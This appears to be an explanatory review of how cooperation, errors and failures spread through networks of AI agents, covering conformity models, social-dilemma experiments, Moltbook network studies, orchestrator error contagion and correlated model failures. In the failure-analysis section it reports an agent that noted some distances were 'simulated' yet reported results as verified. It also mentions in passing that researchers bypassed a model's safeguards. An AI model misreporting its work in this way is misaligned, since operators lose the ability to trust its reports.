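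Learning wasn't essential for this result. At D = 0.18, Weng and Lee also tested agents that broke links at random, with a probability of 10%, and then looked for a cooperator. These agents reached almost full cooperation when they could leave every round. Agents that learned when to leave but chose new partners at random also cooperated a lot at most intervals. So either a good rule for leaving or a good rule for choosing the next partner can be enough.

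### Following the majority

Agents may also conform, which means adopting the most common behaviour around them regardless of what it earns. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, simulated populations in which some agents conformed and the rest copied higher earners. A conformist with k partners, n of which shared its current strategy, switched with probability

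1 / (1 + e^((n − k/2) / 0.1))

This is close to a strict majority rule. A cooperating hub with 20 partners has a less than 0.01% chance of switching to defection if 11 of them cooperate, but is almost certain to defect if only nine do. Under the payoff-gap rule, by contrast, a cooperating hub can keep cooperating among many defectors as long as it earns more than they do.

Cooperation therefore depends on which agents conform. On both scale-free and random networks, it was highest when agents with few partners conformed, lower when the simulation chose conformists at random, and lowest when the hubs conformed. Szolnoki and Perc explain that conformist followers form large uniform groups around a hub, and that groups of cooperators then do better than groups of defectors. If the hubs conform, they follow their neighbours instead of leading them.

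In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026), every agent responds to both payoffs and the majority. Each agent draws a random partner and copies its strategy with a probability that has two parts. The first depends on how much more the partner earns than the agent, and is zero if the partner earns no more. The second is the share of the agent's neighbourhood, including the agent itself, that already uses the partner's strategy. Each agent has its own weight for the two parts.

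Suppose a cooperating hub has 100 partners, 40 of which defect, and earns more than any of them. Without conformity, it never copies a partner. If it gives payoff and conformity equal weight, it has a 40% chance each round of drawing a defector and then about a 20% chance of copying it, so its chance of switching to defection is about 8% per round.

The simulations had 1,000 agents with four partners on average. Conformity helped cooperation on a ring-shaped lattice, made little difference on small-world networks and generally reduced cooperation on scale-free networks. With conformity, every run on a scale-free network ended with either everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. With strong conformity, only about half the runs ended in cooperation, even when contributing to the common pot was very productive.

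The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies calculated payoffs differently. Szolnoki and Perc divided payoffs by the number of partners, so their hubs had little advantage for conformity to remove. Manfredi and colleagues used accumulated payoffs, which normally protect hubs.

Neither study forced an established leader to defect, but the majority rule suggests that a conformist follower with eight partners would ignore the leader's switch to defection if the other seven still cooperated. A follower with only two partners, one of them still cooperating, would defect with a probability of 50%. Conformity would therefore protect well-connected followers much better than poorly connected ones. In a Barabási–Albert network with an average of four partners per agent, half of all agents have only two.

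Language models conform in some settings. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) confirmed that models tend to adopt the majority answer of their peers, and found that the peers' group identity affects how strong this tendency is. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews earlier experiments. In one, all eleven models conformed, although larger models were more independent. In another, models conformed more when more peers agreed and when those peers sounded more confident.

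These experiments are mostly about judgements and answers, where a majority may know something the model doesn't. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that sees everyone else cooperating could follow them or exploit them. The language models tested by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues reacted to how many of their partners had cooperated, but they didn't simply follow the majority.

Network position matters too. In fact-checking experiments, *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that centralised networks reached decisions immediately, but the results depended heavily on the hub's competence. A hub that other agents consult for answers can therefore sway those answers, even if it has no special influence on their willingness to cooperate.

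### People and language models choosing partners

The human baseline is an experiment reported in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011). Participants could pay a cost to give each of their partners twice that amount. Cooperation declined when the network was fixed or reshuffled at random each round, and when people could change partners only slowly. It stayed stable when they could change partners often, because people tended to drop defectors and link to cooperators.

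*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar game with four small language models (Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-3). Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent $0.05 per partner and gave each partner $0.10. After each round, an agent might get the chance to drop a randomly chosen partner or add a randomly chosen new one, and it decided based on what that other agent had just done.

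When all eight agents ran on the same model, Mistral always cooperated, and Llama 3 did so at least 86% of the time. Phi-3 cooperated between 32% and 43% of the time, depending on the starting network, and Gemma 3 between 19% and 76%. Groups of cooperative models gained links, while groups of uncooperative ones such as Gemma 3 lost them. This is consistent with the models preferring to keep cooperative partners.

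But the experiment had no version with fixed partners, so it can't show whether partner choice raised cooperation, as it did among people. Mistral agents, for example, never met a defector in their own groups, so they had nobody to avoid.

Hubs also could not form, because an agent could have at most seven partners and the average number of partners in groups that mixed the four models rose to between 5 and 6.5. The table shows these mixed groups. The last column assumes an agent that always cooperates and gets nothing back.

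| Starting network | Average partners, start and end | Cooperation | Rounds until an exploited cooperator can't pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small-world | 6.25 and 6.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Barabási–Albert | 3.5 and 5.75 | 70% | 5 |
| Random | 2.5 and 5 | 76% | 8 |

Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation on the random network to its structure, but the number of links could also explain it. Agents that couldn't afford to cooperate had to defect, and on the small-world network an exploited cooperator could run out of money after only three rounds. Some of the recorded defection may therefore have been forced by a lack of money rather than chosen.

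Prompt wording had a larger effect than the network. Agents cooperated in 65% of choices under neutral instructions, 93% when asked to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when asked to maximise their own. The models may have cooperated to keep partners and so earn more, or they may have reacted to the wording without working out the consequences.

### Do language models adapt at all?

A leader can start a cascade only if other agents change their behaviour in response. People do respond to changes in their situation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people and models playing with fixed or constantly changing partners. People's cooperation fell from 56.1% with fixed partners to 28.5% with changing ones. This drop makes sense because a partner who won't return has little opportunity to reward cooperation or punish defection.

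Most models showed no such drop. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions. Gemma's cooperation fell the most, from 93% to 88%, while Phi's rose instead, from 28% to 50%. High cooperation among such models is therefore weak evidence that they are responding to incentives.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with five newer production models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Six players started with 40 units each and played ten rounds. In each round, every player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the total reached 120, the players kept their remaining units. Otherwise, they lost everything with a known probability.

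Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share, 20 units, whenever there was any risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, although this could only lose them money. Several correctly identified which of two strategies would earn more at each level of risk but kept contributing the same amount. When the researchers paired a model with five scripted partners that never contributed, the pool couldn't reach its target, so the best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did this.

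Agents like these may be hard to draw into a cascade. If a popular agent stopped cooperating, they might keep cooperating, which would protect the group but leave them open to exploitation. This is only a guess, because the game had no network and no choice of partners. It also applies only to their behaviour within a game, and an operator can still change the population by replacing models.

Huynh and colleagues simulated that kind of replacement by letting agents switch to models with higher payoffs. The outcome depended on whom the agents compared themselves with. When the whole population was a single group of six, the model that contributed least won. In a population of 30 that formed many random groups, the model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

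The reason is that everyone in a group shares its success or failure. If the group reaches the target, a player that gave 10 units keeps 30 and one that gave 20 keeps 20, so a low contributor always looks better than teammates that gave more. But if low contributors often cause their groups to fail, they can do worse on average. With a 90% risk of losing everything, a player with 30 units left keeps only 3 on average if its group fails. An operator that copies the best performer within each team of AI agents may therefore spread free-riding, whereas comparing performance across many teams could favour agents that contribute.

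### The networks agents form on Moltbook

Laboratory groups of eight agents are too small to show what networks agents form at scale. Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides a much larger group. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.5 million comments from the site, with 39,924 accounts in their data. They drew a link from each commenter to the account that wrote the post.

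Half the accounts in the network had written at most one comment, while the most active account had written 120,969, about 8% of the total. Sodano and colleagues then removed accounts and measured the largest part of the network that was still connected. The table shows its size after each kind of removal.

| Accounts removed | At random | Accounts that received comments from the most others | Accounts that commented on the most others |
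|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing the 1% of accounts that commented most widely, about 400, cut off more than 9,000 others. Removing the same number of the most commented-on accounts did very little damage. The accounts that commented widely held the network together, and they weren't necessarily popular.

This result shows that the network's connections are fragile, which doesn't imply that cooperation is. Suppose a newcomer writes one post, and the only comment comes from a bot that replies to everything. Removing the bot disconnects the newcomer from the network, although the newcomer hasn't lost a partner it cooperated with. The analysis counts a useful answer and an advertisement as the same kind of link. Comments also have no fixed payoffs, so a link alone doesn't show whether either side cooperated or defected.

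Few of these links were relationships in which agents could respond to each other. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the first twelve days and found that only about 1% of links between commenters and authors went both ways. The median account was active for less than three minutes. The data included at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so they missed some links around the most popular accounts.

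The agents also rarely chose their partners actively. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that 85.9% of first contacts happened because an agent came across a new post. Mentions, direct messages and popular threads accounted for the rest. An agent may therefore become a hub on Moltbook because of how the site displays posts, or how often the agent runs, more than because other agents choose it as a partner.

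Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Hubs mostly interacted with less connected agents, more so than in human networks. This pattern would favour a cooperating hub if agents copied each other's strategies based on payoff, but none of the data show that Moltbook agents do this.

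People's involvement makes the Moltbook data harder to interpret. The agents follow configuration files that people write, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people also bypassed the site's checks to post large amounts of spam. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, the content that drew the most attention came overwhelmingly from agents that showed strong signs of being prompted directly by people. Hou and Ji therefore call the site a hybrid of people and AI.

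Several hubs that look separate may also have the same owner. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) lists the ten agents whose posts attracted the most comments, and all ten are linked to one account on X, which people use to claim their agents. This link could reflect how the site records ownership, but if one person did control all ten agents, they could all change at once without influencing each other.

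Coordinated activity can also make accounts look influential. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for bursts on Moltbook in which at least five agents reacted to the same post within ten minutes. Posts with such bursts received about 506% more early engagement than similar posts without them, or 365% more after the researchers excluded accounts linked to the site. Some of this difference arises because the burst counts towards a post's engagement. A wave of similar behaviour on Moltbook may therefore come from a script rather than from agents copying a leader.

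### What a direct test would need

A direct test of leader fragility would need a task in which helping a partner leaves the helper worse off and agents can choose whom to work with. It would also need many more than eight agents, so that some could become hubs. Before testing the hubs, researchers should check that the agents respond to incentives and to their partners' behaviour. If agents always cooperate, the absence of a cascade is weak evidence about whether hubs matter.

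Unlike with human participants, researchers can save the entire state of a settled population of AI agents, including every agent's memory, and run it again from the same point. In one version, the most connected cooperator starts to defect but keeps its links. In others, it disappears, an ordinary agent defects instead, or nothing changes. Comparing these versions would separate the effect of that cooperator from the effect of any disturbance and from changes that would have happened anyway.

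The test should also vary what agents can see. If cooperation collapses only when agents can see each other's earnings, payoff copying is the likely cause. If it collapses just as often when they can see only their own partners' moves, retaliation or conformity is more likely. Repeating the test with partner choice switched off after the shock would show whether being able to leave a partner limits the damage.

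Each version would need many runs, since a rare collapse is easy to miss. The chance of seeing no collapse in 20 independent runs is about 1% if a leader's defection ends cooperation in one case out of five, but about 67% if it does so in one case out of fifty.

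## How an error at a central agent spreads through a team of AI agents

In many teams of AI agents, an orchestrator divides a task among several workers, collects their results and passes them to whichever worker needs them next. Suppose the orchestrator of the code-base fleet tells 16 workers that the payment service stores amounts in dollars, when it stores them in cents. One worker writes a refund function on that assumption, another writes tests for the function, and a third documents the format. The orchestrator then reads three reports that agree and plans the next tasks based on them.

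None of these agents has defected. They are spreading a false belief, and no agent gets a higher payoff by holding it. The agents that tested and documented their work even helped the error spread, because they gave others more reasons to believe it.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how errors spread through teams of agents that a single organisation controls. Agents can pass on each other's mistakes, and can also confirm them instead of judging independently. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), an error looks more authoritative with every agent that relays it.

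*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A team of agents noticed a bug in a piece of code, but overlooked it and moved on when the same code carried a comment saying that someone had corrected the bug.

### A contagion model

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a single false statement much like the spread of a disease. An agent has adopted the statement if its output asserts it or relies on it. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted it in round t. Then

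s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

The product runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads. The adoption probability β is the chance that one such agent, if it holds the error, passes it to agent i in a round. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a round. With β = 0.1, an agent that reads messages from three agents holding the error has a 27% chance of adopting it in a round (1 − 0.9³).

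While few agents hold the error, it grows if

βρ > δ

where ρ is the spectral radius of the network. This number measures how strongly the network's links multiply whatever passes along them. To find it, give every agent the number 1, replace each agent's number with the sum of its partners' numbers, and repeat. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per step in the long run.

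In a ring, each agent has two partners, so the numbers double at each step and the radius is 2. In a star with one centre and 16 workers, the numbers grow 16-fold every two steps, an average of 4-fold per step, so the radius is 4.

Let β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. In the star, βρ is 0.4, so a rare error becomes about 10% more common each round. In a ring of 17 agents, βρ is 0.2, so the error becomes about 10% less common each round. Both networks have 17 agents and almost the same number of links (16 in the star and 17 in the ring), so the difference comes from the star concentrating its links on one agent.

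An error can spread at first without taking over the team. In this star, the equation predicts that the error's spread levels off when the centre has a 33% chance of holding it and each worker has about a 10% chance. The equation describes averages, so lucky corrections could still eliminate the error in any single run.

The threshold criterion can also fail to predict that an error will spread. In a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the messages of the agent before it, the spectral radius is zero, so the criterion predicts that errors fade. But when Xie and colleagues sent a harmless marker through a chain of five agents, it reached 92% of them on average. The agents rarely dropped the marker, so one pass along the chain was enough to spread it. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic and don't present it as a calibrated prediction of risk.

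Their data also imply a greater risk of spread than the worked example does. When they fitted the model to teams without any defence, β was between 0.22 and 0.99, and δ was at most 0.1 and often close to zero. With so little correction, almost any network in which messages flow both ways is above the threshold.

### Errors at the centre and at a worker

Xie and colleagues also tested how far errors spread from the centre and from a worker in two software frameworks for star-shaped teams, CrewAI and LangGraph. Errors that started at the centre had an infection rate of 100% in both frameworks. For errors that started at a worker, the rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The teams typically had only four agents, so the gap may be different for an orchestrator with dozens of workers.

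The contagion model predicts a smaller gap. In the star with 16 workers, an error that starts at the centre is present in 2.3 agents on average after one round, compared with 0.8 if it starts at a worker. As long as the error stays rare, the ratio between the two averages settles over later rounds at the square root of the number of workers, which is 4 with 16 workers but only 1.7 with three.

A likely reason for the larger gap is that the model uses the same β for every link. Workers probably treat what the orchestrator tells them as instructions, while the orchestrator treats what they tell it as results to assess. If β differs by direction, growth in a star with n workers depends on

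√(n × β_up × β_down)

where β_up applies to messages from workers to the centre and β_down to messages from the centre to workers. In the example, halving β_up to 0.05 lowers this from 0.4 to 0.28, just below the correction rate of 0.3. A somewhat more sceptical orchestrator could therefore keep a worker's error from taking hold. It would do less against the orchestrator's own errors, since an average of 1.6 workers would still adopt such an error in the first round.

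An orchestrator can also give every worker the same false information at once. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested a similar situation with three language models and six ways of organising a team. The teams answered questions that required combining facts from several documents. A factual error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points.

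An error in shared input doesn't have to spread from agent to agent, so this result is closer to a common-cause failure than to contagion. But a false briefing from an orchestrator would probably do similar damage, because it would leave few agents with information that contradicts it.

### Why some studies find hierarchies more resilient

Huang and colleagues found that hierarchical teams withstood a faulty agent better than flat or linear ones, even though errors at the centre can be very damaging. They put one faulty agent into each of six systems and measured performance on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other, and 23.7% in linear ones.

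In these comparisons, however, the faulty agent was always a worker, such as a coder or a debater. In the hierarchies, a judge or critic then produced the final output, often after seeing several versions of the answer. The result therefore agrees with the low infection rates Xie and colleagues found when errors started at a worker.

Huang and colleagues also tried faulty agents in higher positions in two systems. In both, a faulty agent that gave instructions did more damage than one that carried them out:

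| Coding score with one faulty agent | Agent that gives instructions | Agent that carries them out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Camel | 25.3 | 29.3 |
| MetaGPT | 22.0 | 26.8 |

These differences are modest. Huang and colleagues classify Camel as flat and MetaGPT as linear, and they didn't test a faulty judge at the top of a hierarchy, the case that matters most for an orchestrator. Their agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models.

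A hierarchy should therefore help against workers' errors if the centre checks what it receives. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses this case with a simple model. Suppose each of n workers makes an error with probability p, the centre catches a share d of these errors, and any error that gets through spoils the result. The chance of failure is then

1 − [1 − p(1 − d)]ⁿ

A team of ten workers, each with a 5% error rate, fails 40% of the time without checks and 12% of the time if the centre catches three quarters of the errors. This assumes that workers err independently and that the centre makes no errors of its own. If the centre also had a 5% chance of giving every worker a false premise, the team would fail 16% of the time. Even perfect checks on the workers couldn't bring the failure rate below 5%.

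*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on checking from 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Its measure of error amplification was 17.2 for teams that simply joined the workers' outputs and 4.4 for teams whose orchestrator checked them. But this measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

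Error amplification also didn't significantly predict performance after accounting for other features of the teams. Teams with a checking orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, but 50% lower on a planning task whose steps depended on each other. Checking at the centre probably limits the spread of errors, but it doesn't always improve results.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which teams with feedback loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that broke a linear pipeline. It also warns that an orchestrator's failure affects more of the system than a worker's, and recommends storing the orchestrator's state so that the team can replay its work.

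### How an error differs from a defecting leader

A false statement from an orchestrator can spread as quickly as defection from a leader, but almost everything else about the two processes differs.

| | Leader starts to defect | Orchestrator passes on an error |
|---|---|---|
| What others copy | A strategy | A belief |
| Why they copy it | The leader earns more than they do | They need the information for their own work |
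| What stops it | A cooperating partner that earns more than the defector | Contrary evidence that an agent reads and acts on |
| What happens as it spreads | Defectors run out of partners to exploit | The error appears to have more support |
| Recovery | Often follows, unless no cooperator survives | Needs someone to find and remove the error |

The fourth row explains much of the fifth. Defection lowers the defectors' own payoffs, which gives the remaining cooperators a chance to become leaders again. A false belief has no such limit unless it causes a visible failure. Someone will probably notice if the refund function pays customers a hundred times too much, but a wrong figure in a report may never cause one.

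Error and defection also need different remedies. Greater rewards for cooperation don't help an agent that already believes it is doing good work. Being able to change partners helps only if an agent can tell which partner is wrong.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) show how teams of agents can fail to recover from an error. They had a language model read the full logs of 95 failed runs, nearly all from two kinds of agent team. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In ten runs, a manager had given its team a garbled or entirely different task, so the other agents never saw the real question.

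In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator changed the next step of its plan but kept the false belief on which the plan was based.

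These figures show that noticing a problem isn't enough for a team to recover. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the restored plan, task description or stopping rule would have contained the same fault. The figures don't show how often teams recover, because the sample didn't include teams that corrected their errors in time and succeeded.

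Some wrong answers came from a technical failure, not from anything the agents believed. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Better checking of claims between agents wouldn't have prevented this.

Correcting an error late also means more work to redo. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that early errors in long plans affect every later step. Xie and colleagues found that the amount of contaminated work roughly quadrupled when a correction came at step 6 instead of step 2. This figure doesn't measure whether agents had become harder to convince.

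### Checking claims and tracing their source

Xie and colleagues tested a filter that reads every message between agents, splits it into individual claims, and compares each claim with a record of those it has already confirmed. The filter lets confirmed claims through and returns contradicted ones to the sender with the conflicting evidence. Depending on the setting, it either labels the remaining claims as unverified or checks them against outside sources. The record shows where each claim came from, so an operator can trace an error to its source.

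With this filter, 89% to 94% of runs ended without the error in the final result, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting processed about 4.5 times as much text per usable result as self-review, and the fastest setting about 1.7 times as much.

The filter had to block false claims, because when it only detected them, just 3% of runs ended without the error, about the same as with no protection. Two other methods kept the error out of more than three quarters of final results, but fewer than one run in six produced a result that was both free of the error and usable.

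The star-shaped team was the hardest to protect. In one test, even the strictest setting blocked the error in only 77% of runs. In another, the fastest setting reduced the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that adopted the error fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ was zero, so the team was still above the threshold. The filter had slowed the error, which might have spread further in a longer run.

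Simpler checks can also work well. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge each other's messages and added an inspector that corrected errors in transit. A faulty agent had reduced a linear coding team's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0. But an inspector that runs on the same model as the other agents may miss the same errors they do.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes giving more weight to messages from agents with higher measured confidence. This should help only if confident agents are usually right.

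Finding the source of an error is difficult because the agents that inherited it look faulty too. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and then tried to identify that agent. They succeeded in 43% of cases when they looked for unusual changes in each agent's behaviour, and in 77% when they also subtracted the changes each agent had inherited from others.

They then used this method to choose a single agent to repair. Repairing it raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of an intact team. But the repair restored the agent's original instructions, which wouldn't correct any work that other agents had already based on a false statement from it.

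Checking also takes time and mostly benefits others, so it can create the same dilemma as testing and documentation. If the operator copies the agents that complete the most tasks, the fleet may gradually fill with agents that check less. That would raise β and lower δ, so an error that used to fade could begin to spread.

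## When many agents depend on one model or provider

If the model that all the agents run on goes down, they stop together in a common-cause failure, without any agent having to affect another. A false statement from an orchestrator, by contrast, has to pass from agent to agent.

### The same average, a much worst day

Suppose a fleet has 100 agents, and each fails on 1% of days. On average, one agent fails per day, whether or not the failures share a cause. The table compares agents that fail for unrelated reasons, agents that fail only when a shared component does, and agents whose risk comes half from each.

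| | Unrelated causes | Half and half | One shared component |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no agent fails | 37% | 60% | 99% |
| Chance that at least ten fail | Below 0.00001% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 0.5% | 1% |

Adding agents doesn't reduce the shared part of the risk. In a half-and-half fleet of 10,000, there is still a 0.5% chance each day that every agent fails. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives such a floor on risk for fleets built on a common model, and treats contagion between agents as a separate process with its own threshold.

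Shared dependence can make a fleet more reliable when a task needs every agent. A software release that needs all 100 agents to finish their work succeeds on 37% of days if the agents fail independently, but on 99% if they all depend on one component. The shared component is a problem for fleets that could otherwise keep going with most of their agents working.

Agents can also fail together while they are all still running. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes correlated behaviour from dependence on a few cloud and model providers, and notes that agents trained on overlapping data may converge on similar strategies without coordinating.

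A change to a shared model can look like a cascade. If 100 agents stop testing their changes in the same week, they may have copied a successful agent, or an update to their model may have changed them all. Timing helps distinguish the two causes, because an update reaches every agent that uses the new version at about the same time.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several models protects a fleet from shared errors only if the models err on different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

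Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Buying from a second company may therefore remove only a small part of the overlap.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question what such agreement means. Suppose two models have no connection beyond facing the same questions, half of which are hard. Each gets 5% of the easy questions and 35% of the hard ones wrong, or 20% overall. Both are wrong on 6.25% of the questions, more than the 4% (20% of 20%) one might expect from their overall error rates.

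When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty, much of the excess agreement on both leaderboards disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But their method learns which questions are hard from the models' own mistakes, so if every model in a sample has the same blind spot, it treats the affected questions as hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found no apparent correlation, although these models probably share architecture and training data. The correlation appeared as they added models from other companies.

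Jo and colleagues couldn't establish which explanation was right for Helm. The fleet's current agents fail together in either case, but the explanation matters to an operator choosing a second model. If a task is hard for any model, a second one won't help much, but if the first model's training caused the error, a model with different training might avoid it.

Pairwise comparisons also can't determine how often all models fail at once, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves mathematically. The following example shows why. Each team has three models, A, B and C, and answers four questions.

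| Question | Models that are wrong in team 1 | Models that are wrong in team 2 |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both teams, each model misses two questions and each pair of models shares exactly one miss. But team 1 has a question that every model misses, while team 2 has at least one correct answer to every question.

Chen measured this joint failure rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, all above the prediction. On programming tasks that Chen graded by running the code, the joint failure rate was 7.9%.

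Other evidence on code is somewhat more encouraging. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found correlated failures across all twelve models it tested, regardless of provider, but stronger models' failures were less correlated. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, who looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two strong models might seldom fail on the same task but still make the same mistake when they do.

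### Why everyone may choose the same model

Concern about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, goes back to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would.

For example, suppose three companies each check the same software packages, and a faulty package causes serious harm only if all three miss the fault. The best model misses 5% of faults, and three other models each miss 6%, independently of one another. Any company that switches to the best model lowers its own miss rate. But if all three use it and it always misses the same faults, 5% of faults get past everyone, compared with about 0.02% if each uses a different weaker model. Real models' errors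 overlap, so the benefit of variety would be smaller.

This is structured like a social dilemma, since each company's best choice makes the group worse off. But no company exploits another, and each could adopt the best model without knowing what the others use.

Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, where each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none.

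A shared algorithm can also benefit applicants on average, according to an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that Kim and colleagues cite. Firms still hire about the same number of people, and those who get offers can choose among more firms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* adds that, in Peng and Garg's analysis, outcomes become more variable for high-risk individuals.

Running a fleet of AI agents on a single model gives the operator one set of behaviours to test and one place to fix a fault. If that model is also the most accurate one available, average performance improves. The operator has to weigh these everyday gains against rare failures that affect every agent.

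### A withdrawal and two outages

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners. Three days later, it suspended both models after an export control order barred all foreign nationals from using them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

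The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, with access through outside cloud platforms to follow.

Large users of Fable 5 could switch because Anthropic's other models stayed available. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on 12 June, but kept Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was another option and, according to The Next Web, cost half as much as Fable 5 for input text and 60% as much for output text. Some users also tried to get the decision reversed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

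This was a common-cause failure, since one order removed the model from every user at once. It was more like removing a hub than like a hub switching to defection, because agents that lose a model have no new behaviour to copy. It was also a mild test, because few fleets can have come to depend heavily on a model within three days, and most had presumably been using one of the alternatives the week before.

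A similar withdrawal could happen again. Lawfare described the earlier case as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the administration's wider framework for new models a de facto licensing system. Operators' continuity plans therefore have to cover legal orders as well as technical faults, and a backup from another US company might be subject to the same order.

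A technical fault hit the same model on 16 July. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) traces four and a half hours of elevated errors in Copilot to a model provider. An average of 1.4% of requests failed, with a peak of about 31%. Other models were not significantly affected, and users could avoid the errors by choosing another model or the automatic setting. GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) reports another provider fault two weeks later.

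Even an average error rate of 1.4% can stop many tasks from finishing, because agents make many requests per task. If errors were independent and an agent gave up at the first one, it would finish only about half of its 50-request tasks. Retrying failed requests would prevent most of these failures, but retries add load to a provider that is already struggling.

Failures at several companies are harder to interpret. In September, The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had gone down on the same day, and blamed shared cloud infrastructure. Coincidence is unlikely, because if each service independently had a noticeable fault on one day in ten, all three would have one on the same day about once in three years.

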